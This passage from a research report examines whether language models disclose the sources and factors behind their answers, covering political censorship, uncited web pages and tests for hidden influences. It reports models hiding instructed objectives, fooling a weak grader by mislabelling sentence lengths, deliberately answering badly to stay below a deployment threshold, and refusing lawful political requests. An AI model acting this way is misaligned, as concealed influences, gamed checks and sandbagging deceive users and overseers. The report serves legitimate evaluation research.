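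The 72 off-topic answers are harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service and could not find out whether anything intervenes between the trace and the answer. All 72 answers followed traces that mentioned the topic, but in Naseh and colleagues' tests, R1 typically answered normally if it wrote a trace at all. This difference makes it more plausible that a filter or some other step outside the model changed some of the 72 answers. Running the same 646 prompts on downloaded weights would help determine whether that happened.

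A model can also learn the official line from ordinary training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Both models have American developers, so their training text is a likelier cause than training to comply with Chinese rules. But Pan and Xu found a much smaller difference between languages within a model than between Chinese models and others, so language alone doesn't explain Chinese models' higher refusal rates.

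### Comparisons between countries

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Some Chinese models also invented facts. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The study can't establish that the government's rules caused these differences, because the models differ in many other ways.

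Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but redirected the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

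This is good evidence that the restriction is selective, since the task stays the same and only the sensitivity changes. However, it covers only refusals, not reasoning or sources, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of training and filters. Four American models showed the same pattern, but weaker, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Sensitivity to China therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model follows Chinese rules.

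Refusal rates can also fall without a model becoming more open. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Chinese models evaded 2% of political requests in English and 23% of those in Chinese without openly refusing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to several generations of Qwen. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of them, and two Qwen3.5 models released ten months later refused none. But the newer models' answers averaged 5 out of 5 for following the official line, compared with 4.8 for Qwen3-8B. An AI judge gave these scores, and Frank found that such judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do.

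Frank also compared questions about China with matching questions about other countries, pairing Tiananmen, for example, with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. Of the 38 models that gave usable results, 29, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models he tested, treated the two kinds of question about equally. Small samples had been badly misleading. With eight pairs of questions, the Chinese model Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than the matching topics, but with 32 pairs the gap was only 9 points.

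Western models have political restrictions too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in six languages. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. A model usually refused or left out important facts, but rarely did both. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political prompts that had little or no harmful intent.

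No known study has repeated Qiu and colleagues' comparison of traces and answers for Western safety restrictions. The closest is the red-teaming study in which protected records appeared in models' traces but not in their answers, although it tested confidentiality. Researchers could ask Western open-weight reasoning models such as GPT-OSS about subjects like the history of chemical weapons. They would first have to separate dangerous details, which the answer should leave out, from harmless facts that are omitted along with them.

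## Web sources that are read but not cited

When an AI-written answer includes web links, readers usually assume that the links show where its information came from. If training can teach a model not to mention that it used a leaked answer key, it could also teach a model to use a report from a banned newspaper and cite only an official one. Researchers have found many missing citations, but nearly all of their studies only count pages and don't measure whether models omit sensitive ones more often.

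### How a page becomes a citation

A search-enabled model first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search answers from what it learned in training and doesn't cite the pages it learned from.

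If the model searches, it writes one or more short queries, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and extracts. In conversations that ChatGPT users donated to Amani and colleagues, a prompt that led to a search produced about three queries and 43 results on average. The search engine, rather than the model, can exclude a source at this stage. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but Claude's search engine returned neither. A page that never reaches the model can't influence the answer, so the lack of a citation to it isn't a failure of disclosure.

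The model can then open pages, but it often works from the extracts. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited when writing research reports. A page that these studies count as "read" may only have appeared in the search results.

The model drops most pages when it chooses what to cite. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through a developer interface that lists the pages each search returned. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, but under 4% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Part of this gap comes from the order itself. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight pages in different orders, it cited a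 page in 60% of answers if the page came first and in 43% if it came last.

### About 14,000 answers from spring 2025

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where users put one question to two models and compare the results. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 models. For each answer they calculated

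attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited.

They counted each page once and treated every page in the company's search log as relevant.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

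Strauss and colleagues say in their summary that Sonar gives three or four citations for about ten pages visited, a little below the median in their table. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. Google's developer interface supplies sources in a separate data field, so Google may have expected developers to add some of the missing links.

A simple average would mix up how often a model leaves pages out and how many it leaves out. Since 39% of the answers had no gap, Strauss and colleagues used a hurdle model, which estimates the two separately and multiplies them:

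expected gap = chance of any gap × average size of the gap when there is one.

For a typical question about current affairs with five search results, Sonar had a 99.3% chance of a gap between the pages it read and those it cited, and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. Gemini's figures were 70.3% and 3.04. The expected gaps are almost equal, but dividing each by the chance of a gap shows that, when there was a gap, Sonar left out about three pages on average and Gemini more than four.

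GPT-4o's expected gap was only 0.18 pages, but Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the logs. About 7% of its citations led to pages that its log didn't contain, and a few trials in ChatGPT itself showed far more page visits. The gap will be zero if a company logs only the pages its model cites, however many the model read, and too large if the log includes pages the model ignored. The researchers also didn't test whether removing a page changed the answer, so they counted uncredited pages whether or not those pages had influenced it.

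### Measurements from 2026

These figures describe systems that the companies have since replaced. Chen and Koudas collected 143,249 answers between June and September 2026, and by then only 15.6% of Gemini's had no citation. The figure for Perplexity was 95.8%, but this is probably an artefact, because Chen and Koudas counted only web addresses linked in the text of the answer, whereas Strauss and colleagues also counted numbered references. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, also queried Perplexity's Sonar through the developer interface and recorded 12.9 citations per answer.

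Two other audits, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), give further averages. In some studies the Google figures are for Gemini, and in others they are for AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

| Average citations per answer | ChatGPT | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* | 6.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
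| *Synthetic Sources?* | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| *Sources of Truth*, consumer products | 22.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| *Sources of Truth*, developer interfaces | 3.8 | 11.5 | 12.9 |
| Chen and Koudas, developer interfaces | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.3 |

The studies used different questions and models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But *Sources of Truth* gave both kinds of system the same prompts, and ChatGPT cited almost six times as many pages as the OpenAI model did through the developer interface, so figures for one kind shouldn't be used to describe the other.

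Amani and colleagues measured the share of search results that models cited in real conversations. It was 13.3% for ChatGPT, 19.9% for Claude, 34.1% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Grok. Many of the uncited results were probably useless, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often models use results without citing them.

For their other measurement, they split answers into single claims and had a model check each claim against the pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were not supported by any cited page but were supported by a page that the search returned and the answer didn't cite. This is the best sign of uncredited use in these studies, though the chatbots might have known some of those facts already.

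### Citations added after the answer

A model can also cite a page it didn't use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. The model answers from memory, then looks for a page that seems to support the answer. A reader who checks the link finds the claim there and has no reason to be suspicious. They define a citation as faithful only if the page both supports the statement and influenced it.

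Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give sourced answers. The model answered questions from five passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer into another passage and asked again. When the new answer repeated those words, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but originally uncited, and 12% of the time if it came from a random document.

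Khan and Bhuyan (2026) improved the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by comparing each altered passage with the same passage without the copied words. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

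The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the copied words, the model never cited those passages for those claims. When the researchers altered passages that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers. That figure was 100% without the copied words, so the high rate is not evidence that the copied words attracted citations.

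Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct answers. None showed a detectable drop in how often it moved its citations, although the study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. One of the three did three points worse on the web pages. The lack of improvement is to be expected, since training did not penalize these models for wrong citations.

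Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the test. Once the words are in the passage, a model told to cite its passages could reasonably cite that one. A moved citation shows that the model matches wording, but proving that the original passage had no influence on the answer would take a removal test.

The attribution gap also does not account for post-rationalization. If a model visits five pages and cites three, the gap is two, whether or not the model used the three it cited.

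### Why a page might go uncited

Product design is the best-supported explanation for why models read pages without citing them. Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of models that had answered the same question, and found that each extra page a model visited brought between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations. These rates varied much more among models from the same company than between companies. Perplexity's ranged from 0.19 for one version of Sonar to about 0.45 for a version that reasons before answering. If a company applies the same content rules to all its models, those rules can't explain such a difference.

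A short answer has room for few sources, so summarizing may account for some omissions here too. In the 2025 data, doubling an answer's length reduced the number of missing citations by about 11%. But brevity is a weaker reason to omit a link than to omit an explanation, because an app can list links outside the text.

Legal risk could lead a company to cite less, because a link to a publisher it hasn't paid would be evidence of use, or to cite more, to keep publishers from suing. Strauss and colleagues report that Perplexity increased its citations and began sharing revenue with some publishers in response to accusations about how it credited sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that a licensing deal did not guarantee that a chatbot would cite the publisher accurately, and that chatbots sometimes cited syndicated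 or copied versions of an article instead of the original.

Content restrictions should produce a different pattern, in which particular sources are missing from the citations. Chen and Koudas found something like this with Reddit. For pages equally high on the list, the odds that the OpenAI model would cite a Reddit thread were less than a third of the odds for other pages. However, the odds were almost as low for pages comparing products, which no content rule is likely to forbid. The model may simply favour original sources over discussions of them. When Gemini answered the same questions, 13% of its citations were to Reddit.

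### Training and the choice of sources

No known study has shown that policy training changes which sources a model cites. The closest evidence is about which sources models prefer when the content is the same.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news stories, research papers and products with equivalent content but different named sources. Several models consistently favoured some sources. Two models that shared a Llama base but were trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. The later training evidently affected those preferences, but the study can't show which part of it did.

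Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, created such a preference deliberately. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, always rewarding the choice of the better product. In one version, one shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. After training, the models picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when choosing between equally good products, up from about 50% before. When the name had appeared on the better product only 20% of the time, the models picked that shop's product 25% to 29% of the time.

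The reward depended only on the product, so the preference for a shop was a side effect. Policy training might have a similar effect on citations if graders more often marked down answers based on certain outlets. Song and colleagues rewarded quality and studied which product a model chose, so extending their result to content rules and source citations is an inference.

Preferring some sources is different from disclosing them selectively. A model that seldom used a disfavoured newspaper, but cited it as reliably as any other source whenever it used it, would not be hiding its use of the newspaper.

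A test like the one proposed for DeepSeek-R1, in which the same report appears under the name of one newspaper or another, could separate these explanations if the report had the same place in the search results and the same effect on the answer each time. If brevity or product design caused the omissions, the model should cite both newspapers equally often. If licensing did, the rates should depend on which newspaper had a contract, so the researchers would need to choose two with the same contractual status. A lower rate for the disfavoured newspaper would then point to content restrictions. The evidence would be much stronger if a copy of the model without policy training showed no such difference, since a model can also learn to distrust certain newspapers from ordinary text.

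## How to test a model for selective disclosure

To test a model for selective disclosure, researchers can change only the source of a piece of information and see whether the model still names the source. They can do this instead of searching the model's wording for signs of concealment, as accounting researchers did with company reports. If they test copies of the model from before and after policy training, they can also find out whether the training caused the selective disclosure.

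### A paired test, before and after policy training

The test begins with pairs of items that are equally useful but differ in sensitivity, such as the same professor's opinion in a published interview and in a leaked private email. Researchers would need many such pairs, because the result from a single pair might depend on one word, such as "leaked". They should also choose sources that the model can name without betraying a legitimate confidence, because otherwise the test would count proper discretion as a failure.

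The researchers then ask each question without the item, with the neutral version and with the sensitive version. They keep the cases in which adding the item changed the model's answer to the one the item suggested. If the email changes far more answers than the interview does, the two aren't equally useful, and the researchers need to rewrite the pair.

Researchers then score disclosure separately in the reasoning trace, the visible answer and the reply to a follow-up question. With a combined score, they would miss a model that mentions a leaked email in its trace but leaves it out of its answer. They also score cases in which the information made no difference to the answer, to see how often the model credits a source it didn't use.

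Finally, testers repeat these steps on a version of the model from before policy training. The best comparison is a copy that went through the same training without the penalty for naming sensitive sources. A base model that has only learned to predict text is a poor choice because it may not answer questions like an assistant.

In this invented example, the item changed the answer in 100 cases in each of the four cells below, and the researchers found these disclosure rates in the visible answers.

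| | Before policy training | After policy training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Sensitive source | 58% | 25% | −33 points |

The neutral source shows how much training reduced disclosure in general, perhaps by favouring shorter answers. Subtracting that change leaves the part that is specific to sensitive sources, which statisticians call the difference in differences:

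(25 − 58) − (55 − 60) = −28 points.

With n cases per cell and disclosure rates p, the standard error is

√[sum of p(1 − p) ÷ n] = √[(0.240 + 0.248 + 0.244 + 0.188) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.096.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 19 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −47 to −9. This is good evidence of an effect, but the interval is too wide to estimate its size well. With 400 cases per cell, the margin halves to about 9 points. If an item changes a fifth of the answers, researchers must ask 2,000 questions to get 400 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so the true margin is probably wider if several come from the same question.

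The first view, that models learn to omit what graders mark down, predicts a result like this one. If omissions are by-products of training for short answers, both rates should fall by about the same amount, for example from 60% to 40% and from 58% to 38%. A gap that existed before policy training and didn't grow would suggest that the model learned it from ordinary text. The view that some withholding is proper doesn't predict these numbers, but it determines which pairs belong in the test.

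The model's disclosure rates for neutral and sensitive sources need to be similar before training. If it disclosed neutral sources 90% of the time and sensitive ones only 20% of the time, the rate for sensitive sources couldn't fall by 33 points, however strongly training discouraged disclosure.

### Changes in what the model uses

Training can change which items a model uses as well as which ones it discloses, and a change in use alone could produce the fall in disclosure from 58% to 25%. Suppose the leaked email changed 100 answers before training, and the model disclosed it in 58 of them. After training, the model ignores the email in 44 of those 58 cases and behaves as before in all other cases. The email now changes 56 answers, and the model discloses it in 14 of them, or 25%. But in no case did the model keep using the email and stop disclosing it. A developer might welcome this result,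 because the model relies on leaked material less often.

Researchers can detect this by counting silent uses as well as calculating the rate. In this example, there are 42 silent uses both before and after training. If the model had still used the email in all 100 cases and disclosed it in 25, there would have been 75 silent uses. Researchers can also compare only the 56 questions on which the email changed the answer both before and after training. The model disclosed the email in 14 of them each time.

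Answers can also change by chance. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time whether or not the item is there. A test that runs each question once with the item and once without it will find an apparent influence in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of questions. These cases lower the model's measured disclosure rate even though it has nothing to disclose.

These false cases matter most when training has made real influence rarer. Suppose there are 50 of them before and after training, and the model always discloses 60% of real influences. With 150 real cases before training, the measured rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%. With 50 real cases afterwards, it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The measured rate falls by 15 points even though the model is just as likely to disclose a real influence as before.

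Running each question several times with and without the item solves most of this problem. The researchers might count an item as influential only if the model gives the suggested answer in at least four of five runs with the item and at most one of five without it. In the example with the 10% chance, that would reduce false cases from 9% of questions to about 0.04%. This method requires ten answers per question and misses items that make an answer only slightly more likely.

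### Errors in scoring disclosure

The choice of scoring method can change the measured disclosure rate as much as the effect researchers are looking for does. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of scoring the same reasoning traces. A word search alone gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%, a word search backed by a panel of models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7%. The largest gap between the panel method and Claude for a single model was 30.6 points. That model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of 12 with the panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%.

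The two methods disagreed most over the professor's opinion, with a gap of 43.4 points. In 883 cases, the panel method counted a disclosure and Claude didn't, while the opposite happened twice. Typically, the model noted in its trace that the professor had suggested B, worked through the chemistry, and reported arriving at B as well. The word search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the model gave the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer.

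Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with. The stricter reading seems better for testing selective disclosure. The hint changed the answer in these cases, so a trace that presents that answer as independent work misleads the reader about where it came from.

The choice also decides whether traces seem to disclose the leaked answer key less often than the professor's opinion or more often.

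Researchers can correct for a grader's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. The grader's sensitivity, which has nothing to do with sensitive information, is the share of real disclosures it recognises. Its specificity is the share of non-disclosures it correctly identifies. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate combines correct detections with false alarms:

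observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for models that grade other models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. Correcting for its errors changes an observed rate of 25% to (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 20%. The other three rates become 67%, 60% and 64%, and the difference in differences grows from −28 to −37 points. Its interval widens to roughly −62 to −12, even before allowing for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If those error rates are the same in all four cells, the grader's mistakes make selective disclosure look weaker than it is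 but can't create it.

Comparisons between cells can mislead if the grader makes different mistakes in each. Suppose that after training the model still discloses the leaked email in 60% of cases, but in vaguer words, such as "the correspondence provided". If the grader detects only 40% of these disclosures, the measured rate will be 24%, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that the model now discloses the email less often.

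*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction for grader error to two models can mislead. It measures a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B. A second grader showed a similar gap. In one of the biology comparisons, using the same correction for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. These graders judged whether answers were correct, but the same formula applies to disclosure.

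For this purpose, a model before policy training and the same model afterwards count as two models, so researchers need people to label a sample from each of the four cells. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an idea of how precise a correction based on such labels can be. It used 164 labelled pairs to check GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two reviewers' comments were similar. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With only 70 similar pairs, the estimate of its sensitivity has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

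The correction also fails when disclosure is very rare. With that grader's specificity, it turns any observed rate below 3.2% into a negative number, which the researchers set to zero. Some models disclose so rarely in their answers that their rates would fall in this range.

### Searching for factors the model never mentions

A paired test covers only the influences that researchers think of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline to search automatically for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear as reasons in its explanations. They call any such effect a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

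The pipeline sorts a task's inputs, such as CVs, into ten groups of similar texts. OpenAI's o3 model reads three inputs from each group and proposes factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, another model then writes two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. For example, the same CV might have "(He/him)" or "(She/her)" after the name. The tested model makes a decision about each version and explains it.

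A factor counts as an unmentioned influence if the decisions flip significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases that flipped. To save money, the pipeline begins with about 200 inputs, adds more in stages, and drops factors that the model often cites or that look unlikely to reach significance.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The pipeline found 52 effects, some of them versions of the same one. These effects changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. The pipeline also found effects that nobody had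 reported for these tasks, such as higher loan approval rates for applications written in formal English.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 considered a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Describing applicants as members of an ethnic minority raised Claude's approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, but Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where changing it changed the decision.

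The CVs came from a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, who chose protected attributes by hand and found gender and race effects of 6% to 12% on hiring decisions. The pipeline also found both effects, helped by instructions that gave o3 protected attributes as an example of what to look for. The effects it measured were smaller, at 3% to 5%, which Arcuschin and colleagues note is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that written reasoning reduces such biases.

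### How reliable the pipeline is

When many factors are tested, some will appear to matter by chance, so the pipeline divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors. It also has a model check whether the two versions of each text differ in anything else that could matter. This check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors. For example, longer CVs also contained more achievements, so a preference for them might have been reasonable.

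Arcuschin and colleagues then planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. In 40 tests, they told the model to hide the bias, and the pipeline found it in 34 and got its direction right each time. In another 40, they told the model to state the bias openly, and the pipeline correctly reported none of these biases as hidden. Five repeats of the loan test with Gemma 3 12B found somewhat different factors but never contradicted each other.

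The researchers also checked the model that decides whether an explanation cites a factor. It agreed with two of them on 84 of 100 explanations. Most of its errors were marking a factor as cited when the two researchers had not, so the pipeline is more likely to miss a hidden factor than to falsely report one.

The paired tests are a better guide to whether an effect exists than the 95% intervals, which are probably too wide. The researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, but the pipeline compares two versions of the same application. For 17 of the 52 effects, the interval includes zero, which normally means that an effect might not exist. Claude's ethnicity effect shows how much the two methods can differ. Its interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but its p-value in the paired test is below one in a trillion.

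The definition of a citation is a more serious problem for measuring disclosure, because the pipeline counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, that statement would be false, yet the pipeline would count the factor as openly cited and drop it.

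The pipeline also doesn't test whether models omit sensitive factors more often than harmless ones, because it discards every factor that a model often cites. Some of the factors it keeps are harmless. Formal language raised Gemma 3 27B's loan approvals by 4.4 points, but Gemma cited it in only 2.4% of the cases that flipped, which is close to Claude's rate for ethnicity. Among the discarded factors, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one test, and the model always cited it. The model may have cited location because it is a more respectable reason than race, or because its effect was several times larger.

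A fair comparison would keep the discarded factors and match sensitive and harmless ones by effect size. Arcuschin and colleagues have released their code and raw results, so others could attempt this. They would have to account for the many tests that the pipeline stopped too early to estimate the effect well.

Arcuschin and colleagues compared the standard Qwen2.5-32B assistant with QwQ-32B, which was built on the same base model but had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On the loan task, each model had three unmentioned biases and cited about 97% of the factors that affected its decisions. This suggests that training in reasoning made little difference, but the comparison provides no evidence about content restrictions. The researchers suspect that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination and caused the preference for women and minorities. They note that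 a clean test would need a base model and its trained counterpart.

### What probes can add

A removal test shows that an item changed the answer, but not what happened inside the model. Researchers can study that with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something from a model's activations, such as which answer the model is about to give. To look for undisclosed use, they could train a probe to distinguish cases in which a hint changed the answer from cases in which the model saw the hint but didn't follow it. They could then apply the probe to new answers that don't mention a hint.

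Probes have revealed differences between a model's activations and what it writes. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes in 2026 to show that models often settle on an answer early in the reasoning trace, then keep writing reasoning that has no further role. This result shows when a model reaches its answer, but not which source led to it.

A probe meant to detect whether a hint influenced the answer can easily detect something else. The leaked key is in the prompt, so the activations will probably contain it even when the model ignores it. Hints also tend to change answers on hard questions, so a probe might learn to recognise hard questions instead of the hint's influence. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the answer changes.

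A probe trained on professors' opinions might also work badly on leaked keys. It would then miss more cases involving leaked keys, and researchers could mistake this for a difference in how the models respond to the two hints. They would need to check the probe's accuracy separately on sensitive and neutral items, as they would for a grader.

### Training models to admit errors

Asking a model directly is much easier than using probes, but models often answer wrongly. One censored Qwen model did worse than chance when asked whether its last answer was accurate. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make such answers more honest by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the assistant answered a school-level question correctly and then confirmed that its answer was true; in the other half, it answered wrongly and then admitted it. According to the conference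 version (2026), the model learned to make these mistakes as well as to admit them.

The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective in its system prompt and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it worked as a tutor and had to get the student to accept a suspicious link. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and scored its replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases.

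Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model revealed as much when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story as when they didn't. The training changed what the model admitted, but it still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before.

This is an impressive result from so little training, but the model reported the hidden objective it had been given whether or not it had completed it. It completed the objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Someone testing disclosure needs to know whether the leaked email changed the answer, not just whether the model read it. A test of disclosure would therefore have to include cases where the model sees information but ignores it, to check whether it also confesses to using it. The control runs can't show this because they contained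 no hidden objective.

The wording of the question also mattered, as the retrained model was less likely to admit to harmful behaviour than to a hidden goal. Li, Phuong and Tan give two possible reasons. Some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful, and earlier training may have made the model reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to itself. If the second reason is right, policy training can make even these self-reports selective.

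### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more ambitious version. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model therefore loses no reward in training by admitting that it broke a rule, which removes the penalty that, on the first view, causes omissions.

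OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, a weak grader that was bad at counting words scored both the answers and the confessions. When asked to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)". In its confession, it admitted that it had not kept to the word counts. As training continued, the model's answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because admitting a fault is easier than inventing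 a convincing defence. This argument is weaker when the model admits nothing, because checking its confession may be as hard as checking the original answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tried confessions on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which are much closer to this report's question. In many of them, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning trace, though confessions helped in some cases. The researchers consider the worse results unsurprising because confessions report wrongdoing, and following a hint often isn't wrong.

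Confessions in their present form would give misleading results in a paired test. A model has reason to confess to using a leaked email but not a published interview. It could therefore disclose the email more often than the interview in its confessions, but less often in its answers. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask the model for every source that affected its answer, whether or not using it broke a rule.

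Another of OpenAI's tests shows how a confession can leave out what influenced the model's behavior. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model admitted in many of its confessions that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so because of the threshold. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

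### Who can run these tests

Many of these methods are open to outsiders, but the comparison that could show what caused the omissions usually isn't.

| Test | What it requires | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test on visible answers | Ordinary access to the model | Anyone |
| Search for unmentioned factors | Ordinary access to the model | Anyone |
| Paired test on reasoning traces | Raw traces | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer and evaluators it chooses |
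| Probes | The model's activations | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer |
| Training to admit errors | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Outsiders, where the developer allows it |
| Confession training | Control over reinforcement learning | The developer, or outsiders with an open-weight model and enough computing power |
| Test before and after policy training | Versions with and without the training | The developer, or outsiders who can repeat a published training recipe |

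An outsider who has only the finished model can still test whether it discloses selectively. In the invented example, the trained model disclosed 55% of neutral sources and 25% of sensitive ones. With 100 cases of each, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is enough to show selective disclosure. It doesn't show that policy training caused the gap, since the model might have learned to disclose selectively from ordinary text. Comparing two public releases doesn't identify the cause either, because a company usually changes much more than its content rules between releases.

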